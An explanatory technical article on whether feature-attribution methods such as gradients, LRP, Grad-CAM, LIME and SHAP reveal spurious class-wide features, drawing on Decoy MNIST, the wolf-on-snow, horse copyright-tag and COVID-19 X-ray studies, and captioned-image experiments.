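# Whether feature-attribution methods detect spurious features shared by all examples of a class

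## The problem and the methods tested on it

Feature-attribution methods are techniques for inspecting machine-learning models. They score how important each part of the input (a pixel, a region, or a word) is to a single prediction. For an image, the scores form a second image, called an attribution map or saliency map. People use these maps, among other things, to look for models that reach the right answer from the wrong evidence. The simplest experiment on whether the maps reveal such evidence uses handwritten digits.

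MNIST is a standard set of 28×28-pixel grey images of the digits 0 to 9. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made a variant called Decoy MNIST by putting a 4×4 grey square in a random corner of every image. In the training images, the square's grey level is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so every 0 has a white square (255), every 3 a light grey one (180) and every 9 a nearly black one (30). In the test images, the grey level is random. A small network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing on ordinary MNIST. On Decoy MNIST, the same kind of network reached 99.6% in training but only 55% in testing, so it had learned to use the square. It still used the digit to some extent, since guessing would give about 10%. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to the decoy rule being fairly complex, with ten shades to distinguish, and the digits being fairly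 easy to classify.

The square is a decoy, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Other researchers call decoys shortcuts, confounders or Clever Hans effects. A class-wide decoy is one that appears in every training example of a class and in no example of another class. Each of the ten grey levels is a class-wide decoy. The strokes of the digit are the intended feature, which the model is supposed to use. Models can also learn decoys that nobody planted. For example, one classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

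Researchers need to establish whether a model relies on a decoy before they look at a map. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, recommend comparing a model trained on decoy data with one trained on the original data. If the first model relies on the decoy, its accuracy on the original data should be substantially lower. A more direct check is the paired-input test, which compares a model's output on the same input with the decoy (a marked input) and without it (an unmarked input). A decoy model is one that this test has shown to rely on the decoy, and a clean model is one that it has shown not to.

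Accuracy on test data that carry the same decoy cannot show whether a model relies on it. If every 3 in the test set has the light grey square that every 3 had in training, a model that uses the strokes and a model that uses the square will both answer 3, so their accuracy will be the same. The decoy may even help, since the network of Ross and colleagues did better on training images with squares than on training images without them. Test sets commonly contain the decoy because people usually make them by holding back part of the data they collected. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, point out that accuracy then stays high throughout model selection and evaluation, and can drop sharply once the model is used on data from another source. An auditor who already knows of the decoy can remove it and test the model again, but one who does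 not know of it needs a way to find it, which is the argument for using attribution maps.

### How the methods work

The model's score for one class on an input x is f(x), where x has features x₁, x₂ and so on. In an image, the features are pixel values.

The **gradient** map records how fast f would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. Near any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and its weights are the derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, which one backward pass computes. Simonyan and colleagues mapped the absolute values of these derivatives, taking the largest across the colour channels at each pixel. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the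 pixel's value. Both methods can fail when f saturates, meaning that it has levelled off and barely responds to small changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), where raising x from 0 to 1 raises f by 0.993, but the derivative at x = 1 is only 0.034. Similarly, if a decoy has already made a network certain of its answer, the derivatives at the decoy's pixels may be small.

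**SmoothGrad** was designed to reduce the speckle that gradient maps of images tend to have. It adds random noise to each of n copies of an image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps (*SmoothGrad*, 2017). *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the usual noise level as a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest pixels. The same averaging works with other gradient-based methods. If the maps keep their signs, the average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output for an image is the original model's mean output over the noisy copies. This does not hold if the maps use absolute values.

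**Integrated Gradients** deals with saturation by collecting the gradient along a path. The user picks a baseline x′, often a black image, and the method follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Feature i receives

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which is the feature's total change times its average derivative on the way. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so in the saturation example the feature gets its full 0.993. In return the result depends on the baseline. A pixel that equals its baseline value scores zero whatever the model does with it, so a black decoy is invisible from a black baseline. In Decoy MNIST the square that marks a 9 starts with a multiplier of 30, where the square that marks a 0 has 255.

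**Guided Backpropagation** alters the backward pass. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. An ordinary backward pass lets a signal through a ReLU unit only if the unit's input was positive. The deconvolutional network, an older visualisation technique, lets the signal through only if the signal itself is positive. Guided Backpropagation imposes both conditions. The resulting maps look clean but are no longer derivatives of the model's output.

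**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) distributes the score f(x), as relevance, backwards through the layers to the pixels. Under the basic rule, unit j divides its relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions: unit i gets the fraction zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the activation of i times the weight of its connection to j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to f(x). Some variants add a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and others favour positive contributions. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the variant with the constant reduces to gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey also note that some rules can assign relevance to a feature on which the model does not depend, which matters when the feature is a suspected decoy.

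**Grad-CAM** uses the output of a network's last convolutional layer, a stack of small feature maps that each show where in the image some pattern occurs. The method weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, then adds the weighted maps together. It sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image, producing a coarse heatmap that leaves out evidence against the class.

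**LIME** needs no access to the network's internals. It divides an image into superpixels, which are small patches of adjoining pixels, and makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches replaced by the average of neighbouring pixels. It runs the model on all the copies, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches were intact, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues needed about 1.5 seconds for a LIME explanation, compared with 45 microseconds for a gradient.

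**SHAP** comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and rests on the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Let v(S) be what a set S of players would win without the rest. Let the players join in random order, note how much each one raises v on arrival, and average over all possible orders. With d players, player i receives

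φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In SHAP the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when one knows only the features in S. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose scores add up to the output, only Shapley values also satisfy two further conditions: an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution rises. An exact calculation needs 2^d values of v, so most software samples.

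The proof doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be unknown. Averaging the model's output over the values that the unknown features take in data that match x on S gives conditional Shapley values. Averaging over their values in all the data, whatever S contains, gives marginal (also "interventional") Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and used the marginal one as an approximation. The two averages give very different results for a class-wide decoy, as the example below shows.

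The experiments also include two techniques that do not score input features. Concept activation (TCAV) uses example images of a concept, such as a hospital tag, to measure how sensitive a class score is to the network's internal representation of that concept. Influence functions rank training examples by their estimated effect on a prediction.

### Two models that agree on all the training data

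In a simple example, each input has two features, the intended feature x₁ and the decoy x₂, and each is 0 or 1. Half the training examples are positives, (1, 1), and half are negatives, (0, 0), so both features always equal the label. Model A outputs x₁ and Model B outputs x₂. They give the same outputs on all the training data and on any test data of the same kind. The paired-input test distinguishes them by removing the decoy from a positive example, which changes (1, 1) to (1, 0). A's output stays at 1, while B's falls to 0.

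On the marked positive, gradient times input gives (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, which is correct for both. On the unmarked positive, B gets (0, 0) because x₂ is 0, even though the derivative with respect to x₂ is still 1. The explanation therefore omits the decoy, although B depends on nothing else. The training negatives don't reveal the decoy either, because both models get (0, 0) on them. The scores (x₁, x₂) for positives under several methods are as follows.

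| Method | A, marked | B, marked | A, unmarked | B, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input; Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Marginal SHAP | (½, 0) | (0, ½) | (½, 0) | (0, −½) |
| Conditional SHAP | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) | (¾, −¼) | (¼, −¾) |

The plain gradient gets all four cases right, but only because the models are linear, so their derivatives are the same everywhere. In a real network, a ReLU unit that responds to the decoy is off when the decoy is absent and passes no gradient back. Marginal SHAP also does well. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive the score wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. A missing decoy therefore counts against the class, as it does for B, but someone who looks only at positive scores would overlook it.

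Conditional SHAP gives the same attributions for both models on marked positives. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the case of model A. With nothing known, the expected output is ½. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises it to 1, because in the data x₁ must then be 1 too. If x₁ is already known, learning x₂ changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives x₂ an attribution of ¼, even though A does not use it. The same reasoning applies with more than two features. On an input from the data, every conditional expectation is an average of the model's outputs over inputs that occur in the data, and A and B agree on all of those. Conditional Shapley values computed on data with a class-wide decoy therefore cannot distinguish any two models that agree on that data, however differently they work.

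Researchers disagree about whether crediting unused features is a fault. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some welcome it, since such a feature does carry information about the output, while others find it paradoxical. *Null importance* (2026) traces the effect to small coalitions, where a feature that is redundant in the full model still adds predictive information. Janzing and colleagues favour the marginal version, arguing that explaining a model means asking what happens when someone sets its inputs. The objection is that this version runs the model on combinations such as (1, 0), which never occur in training, so the network has to extrapolate. This drawback seems acceptable for finding decoys, since A and B differ only on such combinations.

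### Misses and false alarms

An experiment can test a method on a decoy model or a clean one, using marked or unmarked inputs. The table lists what an ideal method would show for each of the four combinations.

| | Marked input | Unmarked input |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoy model** | The decoy stands out. If it does not, that is a miss. | The decoy's absence shows, for instance as a negative score. If nothing points to the decoy, that is a miss. |
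| **Clean model** | The intended feature stands out and the decoy scores nothing. If the decoy stands out, that is a false alarm. | Only the intended feature stands out. |

A method misses the decoy if its attributions for a decoy model do not show it, and raises a false alarm if its attributions for a clean model highlight it. Gradient times input misses the decoy in B, the decoy model, on unmarked positive examples. Conditional SHAP raises a false alarm for A, the clean model, on marked positive examples.

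Attribution methods can also miss a visible decoy in a trained network. Ross and colleagues joined four measurements of iris flowers to thirty measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. The network's average test accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. Input gradients were large on the flower measurements, but LIME identified a single important feature, a tumour measurement, even when they varied how it perturbs its inputs.

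Three questions about such results are easily confused: whether the map highlights the decoy, whether it does so only when the model uses the decoy, and whether a person who does not know about the decoy would notice it. On Decoy MNIST, the maps do highlight the decoy. In an image of a 7 that the network misclassified as a 3, both the gradient and LIME highlighted the decoy square.

Testing whether the highlight depends on the model's use of the decoy requires a comparison with a clean model, because a bright square on a dark ground could attract high scores for other reasons. *Correcting Classification* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2021) provides something close to this comparison for a version of Decoy MNIST with a square in all four corners. A network trained on this version was 72.5% accurate when the squares had random grey levels, against 98.7% for a network trained without squares, so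 it clearly relied on them. Further training to ignore the squares raised its accuracy to 97.0%. It also reduced the squares' share of the total attribution from 8.0% to 3.1% in gradient maps, from 7.8% to 1.9% with DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP), from 6.3% to 2.5% with Grad-CAM, and from 18.1% to 5.0% with occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in output. All four methods therefore ranked the two versions of the network correctly on average. But an auditor who had only the original network would have had little reason for suspicion from the first three methods, because the squares fill 8.2% of the image (64 of 784 pixels) and those methods gave them no more than that share of the attribution.

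Decoy MNIST is a poor test of whether attribution maps help people find a decoy they don't know about, because anyone can see the squares without a map. Idahl and colleagues say a decoy should be hard to spot in the raw data, and they criticize most evaluations for showing people only inputs that contain it. They removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a set of film-review sentences. A language model trained on the rest scored 47.5%, no better than chance, on test sentences containing the word. Integrated Gradients made the fault easy to see in sentences with "movie" but did not reveal it in the others. Since fewer than 3.3% of the sentences had the word, someone checking a few at random would probably have missed the fault. A class-wide decoy is easier to come across, since every example of the class carries it. But a person who has never seen the class without the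 decoy has nothing to compare it with, and may take the highlighted region for part of the object.

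## Wolves on snow, horses with a copyright tag and COVID-19 X-rays

Attribution maps are known for exposing spurious features largely because of three findings. In 2016, researchers used LIME to show that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In 2019, another group used LRP to show that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. In 2020, a third group used a relative of Integrated Gradients on networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and found that they relied on text markers and the patient's position. There is good evidence that all these models used the spurious features. How well the findings show that attribution maps can detect such features depends on what the researchers knew beforehand, whether they also applied the method to a clean model, and how they confirmed what they saw.

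### A classifier built to fail

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people would notice. They hand-picked 20 photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, which made snow a spurious feature shared by the whole wolf class. They passed the photographs through the first layers of Google's pre-trained Inception image network and trained a logistic regression on the resulting features. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

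The wolf experiment leaves little doubt that the classifier used the background, although it was not a paired-input test, because nobody compared the same animal with and without snow. It also doesn't show whether the spurious feature was snow or just brightness, since an attribution map that highlights a patch of snow would look the same in both cases.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators independently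 judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background, and the majority view counted.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. Ribeiro and colleagues report that the 12 who named snow at first had all speculated about other patterns too, and that the students were much more certain the second time.

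The change is large, but the ten photographs already contained a strong clue. The classifier got a wolf without snow and a husky on snow wrong, and these are the examples that separate the animal from the background. An auditor whose photographs resembled the training ones would see no such mistakes. The study also had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The students never saw explanations of a classifier that used the animal. If LIME had happened to highlight some snow for such a classifier, they might well have blamed the snow again.

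In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the test more carefully. They trained a version of Inception on a similar set of husky and wolf photographs, so that it relied on the background, and recruited 242 people online. In each of three rounds, each person saw five photographs with the model's answers, then tried to predict its answers to seven new ones. Most groups also saw attribution maps with the first five photographs, but nobody saw maps while predicting. The model was wrong about half the photographs, so a person who just named the animal would score about 50%.

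Each person saw only one kind of explanation, which rules out the second-look problem. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps of what tends to catch the eye in a picture, computed without the model, to control for the possibility that any map makes people pay more attention. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that each group predicted correctly.

| Map shown | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
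|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Eye-catching regions, computed without the model | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| Gradient times input | 65.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Gradient | 53.9 | 69.6 | 73.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Occlusion | 71.0 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |

Over the three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad did significantly better than no map, but the other three methods did not. The most useful maps on these photographs were the simplest, as measured by compressed file size, which fits the success of Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps. A common measure of a map's quality, how fast the class score falls as the highest-scoring pixels are deleted, did not predict which maps would help people.

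So people can learn from maps what a decoy model does, and some methods help much more than others. Snow is an easy case, though, since it lies apart from the animal and everyone recognises it. When Colin and colleagues asked people to predict how a standard network would tell kit foxes from red foxes, no method helped. Their explanation is that a map shows which regions matter to the model but not what it responds to there, and the important regions look alike in the two foxes. Their husky test also gave people even more help than the original had, because the model misclassified half of the photographs, and again nobody saw maps of a clean model.

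### The horse and the copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a spurious feature that nobody had planted. It was in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes, and had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. The paper compares a Fisher vector classifier with a deep network. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that feeds statistics on small local patterns in the image to a linear classifier. The deep network was pretrained on ImageNet, a far larger collection, and then trained further on PASCAL photographs.

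The two models were about equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks pictures of a class above the rest, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. The network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps often highlighted the lower left corner of the photograph, which contained a small copyright tag. The researchers then checked the data and found such tags on about one fifth of the horse photographs, in both the training and the test images. The photographs came from the same online collection of horse pictures.

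They then ran paired-input tests, both removing and adding the tag. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared, and the rest of the map stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. Erasing the tag left the network's output and maps virtually unchanged. Across the whole test set, the Fisher vector classifier also detected a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without, whereas the tag made little difference to the network.

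This is much stronger evidence for attribution maps than the wolf experiment. The researchers didn't know about the tag until the maps highlighted it, and editing the images confirmed that the classifier used it. They also made maps for another model, which the same edit had shown did not use the tag, and those maps did not highlight it.

The comparison is loose, however, because the models differ in design and training data, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for each. For the Fisher vector classifier, they spread the relevance of each local pattern evenly over the image patch it came from. For the network, they used a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Some of the difference between the maps could therefore come from the rules. A closer comparison would use a second Fisher vector classifier, trained on the same photographs with the tags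 removed. This comparison matters because a map can highlight a mark that the model does not use, as a 2026 re-examination of the horse-tag inference found with watermarked photographs of cats and dogs.

### Sorting the maps by machine

Looking through thousands of maps takes a long time, and a person can easily miss a pattern that occurs in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a class into groups so that a person only has to look at a few from each group.

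1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each map to a small grid, here 20×20 cells, by adding up the relevance within each cell.
3. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps. Set wᵢⱼ = 1 if map i and map j are linked and 0 if they are not.
4. Put these numbers in a matrix W, put each map's number of links on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W.
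5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of groups.
6. Use the eigenvectors to assign each map to a group, and inspect examples from each group.

The eigenvalues count the groups because of a simple identity. For any list v that gives each map a number,

vᵀLv = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ)².

The sum is zero only if linked maps have the same number. If the maps fall into m groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, and L has exactly m eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the m smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the next is clearly larger. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L that has the same property.

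For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. The four groups showed a horse and rider, a tag in upright photographs, a tag in wide photographs, and the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, and the tag falls in different cells depending on the shape of the photograph. The network's maps formed a single group. The photographs also formed a single group when the researchers clustered them instead of the maps, so clustering the raw data did not separate the tagged images.

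The team already knew about the tag by then, but SpRAy revealed a new problem in the aeroplane class. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges, which usually gave aeroplane pictures a plain blue border. The team had looked through the network's maps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong, but SpRAy separated out a group of aeroplane maps with relevance on the border. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which showed that the network relied on the border even though it did not rely on the tag.

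SpRAy separated the tagged horses because four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, and the classifier had to recognise those in some other way. If the tag had been a class-wide decoy, in the same place in every horse photograph, and the classifier had used little else, every map would have had a bright spot in the same cells. The maps would then have formed one group, with the jump after the first eigenvalue. SpRAy found the same pattern for the network that relied on the horses themselves. Counting the groups therefore can't distinguish a model that relies entirely on a class-wide decoy from a clean one.

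SpRAy could still produce several groups if the decoy's position varied. The maps for Decoy MNIST, for example, might form four groups, one for each corner that the square can occupy. An auditor would have good reason to be suspicious, but would have no group without the decoy for comparison. If the model used both the tag and the horse, the groups might reflect the horse's pose, with the tag in all of them. In either case, the auditor could identify the decoy by looking at a typical map from a group and seeing that the highlighted region has nothing to do with the class. That is easy for a tag in a corner and harder for snow under a wolf. Sorting the maps saves time, but if every horse photograph has the tag, the auditor still needs horse photographs from another source for comparison.

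Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in conditions close to this limit. In their 2026 reproducibility study, they trained models on small datasets in which the decoy predicted the class almost perfectly, so only a few images broke the pattern. Several methods for correcting a decoy model require labels showing which images contain the decoy. They ran each of these methods twice, once with the true labels and once with labels obtained by clustering LRP maps with SpRAy. They conclude that SpRAy has difficulty with complex features and with groups of very unequal size, which is an obstacle to using the correction methods in practice. The only correction method in the study that needs no such labels, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, was also the most consistently effective. It adds copies of the training images, each changed slightly so that the model's answer reverses.

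This imbalance is most extreme when every image in a class contains the decoy, so SpRAy is likely to become unreliable well before then. However, Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative for finding the groups, apart from labelling images by hand.

### COVID-19 X-rays from different hospitals

In 2020, many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that several of these groups had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. In such a dataset, any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the images or how the hospital positioned its patients, predicts the diagnosis.

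The researchers built such a dataset, in which all 312 positive X-rays came from a public collection assembled from scientific articles and websites. Of the roughly 112,000 negatives, 96 came from the same collection and the rest from a single American hospital. The researchers also built a dataset that they expected to be safer, using only X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. But its 1,596 positives came from an archive covering several hospitals, and its 96,270 negatives came from another archive covering one hospital in an earlier period. The source as a whole was a class-wide decoy, although a particular trait of it, such as an arrow drawn on the image, might appear on only some of the X-rays.

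DeGrave and colleagues trained networks of a type used in earlier studies and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network scores a random positive X-ray above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Networks trained on the mixed-source dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out X-rays from the same sources but 0.76 on those from Valencia, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Valencia data fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the mixed-source data. The drop persisted with simpler models. It also persisted when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so differing definitions of a positive case do not explain it.

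The team suspected from the start that such data would lead networks to recognise the source, according to a 2021 account by the Allen School, the computer science school at the University of Washington where they work. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they first measured the drop in performance on outside data, then used attribution maps to find out which traits were responsible. The work therefore did not test whether someone without that suspicion would discover from the maps that the networks relied on a decoy.

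The COVID-19 study made its maps with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. The baselines were negative X-rays from the training data, so a map shows what makes an image score differently from a typical negative. This avoids a problem with using a single black baseline, which gives black pixels no attribution even if they affect the score. Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Many highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which, and these differed in style between the data sources. Others highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart or the diaphragm. In one positive X-ray the brightest regions were the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm stood out.

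The highlighted region varied so much that a few maps could easily have given the wrong impression. "Problems only become clear once you look at many images," Joseph Janizek said in the Allen School account.

The researchers edited X-rays to test what the maps suggested. When they swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. For the positive image it fell only from 99.99% to 98.7%, which suggests that the image contained plenty of other evidence the network used, genuine or not. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score by as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score by more. The researchers also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners,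 where they tended to appear in positive ones. This increased the odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold, but the probability stayed below 1%.

They also trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and vice versa. These networks altered the markers and borders of the images, and the classifiers usually assigned the altered X-rays to the new class. This is weaker evidence of a decoy than the result from swapping markers, because the networks also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as real disease and recovery would.

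The maps pointed to the markers and shoulders, and the marker swap confirmed that the networks used the markers. DeGrave and colleagues could also see the differences in markers and borders without a map, by averaging all the images from each source, but they needed the edits to show that the networks used these differences. They had no model free of spurious features on which to test Expected Gradients, because the Valencia networks relied on such features too. Nobody therefore knows how often the method would highlight a bright letter on a dark X-ray background when the network ignores the letter.

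The drop in performance on outside data may understate how much the networks rely on spurious features. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, about as well in a new hospital as in the old one. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both hospitals, a network can use it and still do well on the outside data. Some of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may therefore come from spurious features too, and the researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance reflects signs of the disease.

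Attribution maps may not reveal every spurious feature in such data either. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study of COVID-19 X-ray collections, found that image sharpness and contrast differed between positives and negatives in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but found no such difference in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness and contrast belong to the whole image, so there is no region for a map to highlight. Ribeiro and colleagues had already noted that if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", LIME cannot explain why by showing which patches mattered.

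## Changing how closely the decoy follows the class: captions, pasted dogs and chest X-rays

Only about a fifth of the horse photographs carried the copyright tag, a share that nobody had chosen. Researchers who plant a decoy themselves can control this share, training one model on data where the decoy always appears with the class and others on data where it appears with the class less often or never. If they also measure how much each model relies on the decoy, they can check whether the decoy's attribution rises and falls with that reliance.

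Experiments of this kind show that some methods track how much a model relies on a decoy, but a method that does well with one decoy can do badly with another. Class-wide decoys also affect models less predictably than one might expect. Some networks largely ignored a class's decoy, and one recognised a class by the absence of the other classes' decoys.

### Captions on photographs

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), where they wrote one-word captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each on data with a different probability p that a photograph's caption was a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the name of its class. At p = 0, every cab had "cab" written at the bottom, so the caption was a class-wide decoy. At p = 1, the captions carried no information about the class.

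To find out which cue a network used, they tested it on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on the caption should do badly. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every p, even when the caption was always right. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with p, so the networks that had seen more reliable captions depended on them more. A network trained with a class-wide decoy therefore may not rely on it, and the same network can depend on the decoy for one class and hardly at all for another.

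Accuracy without captions is only an approximate measure of reliance, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier two-feature example, a Model C that outputs 1 if either the intended feature or the decoy is 1 would get every unmarked positive right, so this test would class it with the models that use the intended feature. But Model C also outputs 1 for (0, 1), a negative example with the decoy. The test misses this error because it only checks whether the intended feature is enough for the right answer.

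TCAV measures reliance from inside the network, in four steps.

1. Run example images of a concept, and a set of random images, through the network and record the activations at one layer.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary points towards the concept.
3. For each image x of a class, compute the derivative of the class score in the direction v. If a(x) stands for the activations and h for the class score as a function of them, this is ∇h(a(x)) · v.
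4. Report the fraction of the class's images for which the derivative is positive.

Step 2 produces a vector even if the "concept" is a random set of images. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. For the caption concept, they used captioned images with the pixels outside the caption shuffled. The scores agreed well with the accuracy test. The cab picture scored high for every network, and the cucumber picture's score rose with p.

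They then asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the same thing from attribution maps, which Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad produced for the networks with p = 0 and p = 1. Each person saw maps for only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, the person saw four photographs with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

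The ratings identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so neither was consistently better.

People made two errors about cabs. At p = 0, they thought the caption mattered more than the picture. The test may be partly at fault, since a network like Model C could respond to captions and still classify images correctly without them. At p = 1, people judged the two cues equally important, although the network was trained on random words, which could not help it classify images. This second error is close to a false alarm, and Model C does not explain it.

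### Letter tags, and a network that used their absence

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, repeated the caption experiment with a test that would catch Model C. They kept the three classes but replaced the words with tags, which were letters in coloured squares of random size and position: a purple Z for zebras, a magenta T for taxis and a cyan C for cucumbers. They trained five networks, with tags on 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the training images respectively. Then they tested the networks on images with the wrong tag, putting a Z on taxis, a T on cucumbers and a C on zebras. A network classifies these images correctly only if it gives more weight to the object than to the tag.

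Accuracy on the wrongly tagged images fell as the share of tagged training images rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks classified as taxis because of the T. The networks misclassified few taxis with a Z until the share reached 100%.

The network trained with tags on every image had learned the T and the C but not the Z. It classified any image without a T or a C as a zebra, whether or not the image had a Z. Removing the T from a taxi would therefore have made the network classify it as a zebra. This strategy worked in training because, with three classes and a tag for each, two of the tags are enough to sort every image.

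Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients highlighted the T for taxis and the C for cucumbers. They didn't highlight the Z for zebras, and De Santis and colleagues describe those maps as covering the entire image. The maps are correct to leave out the Z, since it played no part in the decision. But an auditor who looked only at zebras would find no decoy, even though the network was sorting images by their tags, because the absence of a T has no location that a map could highlight. The auditor would have found the problem by looking at the maps for the other two classes, which is a good reason not to audit a class on its own.

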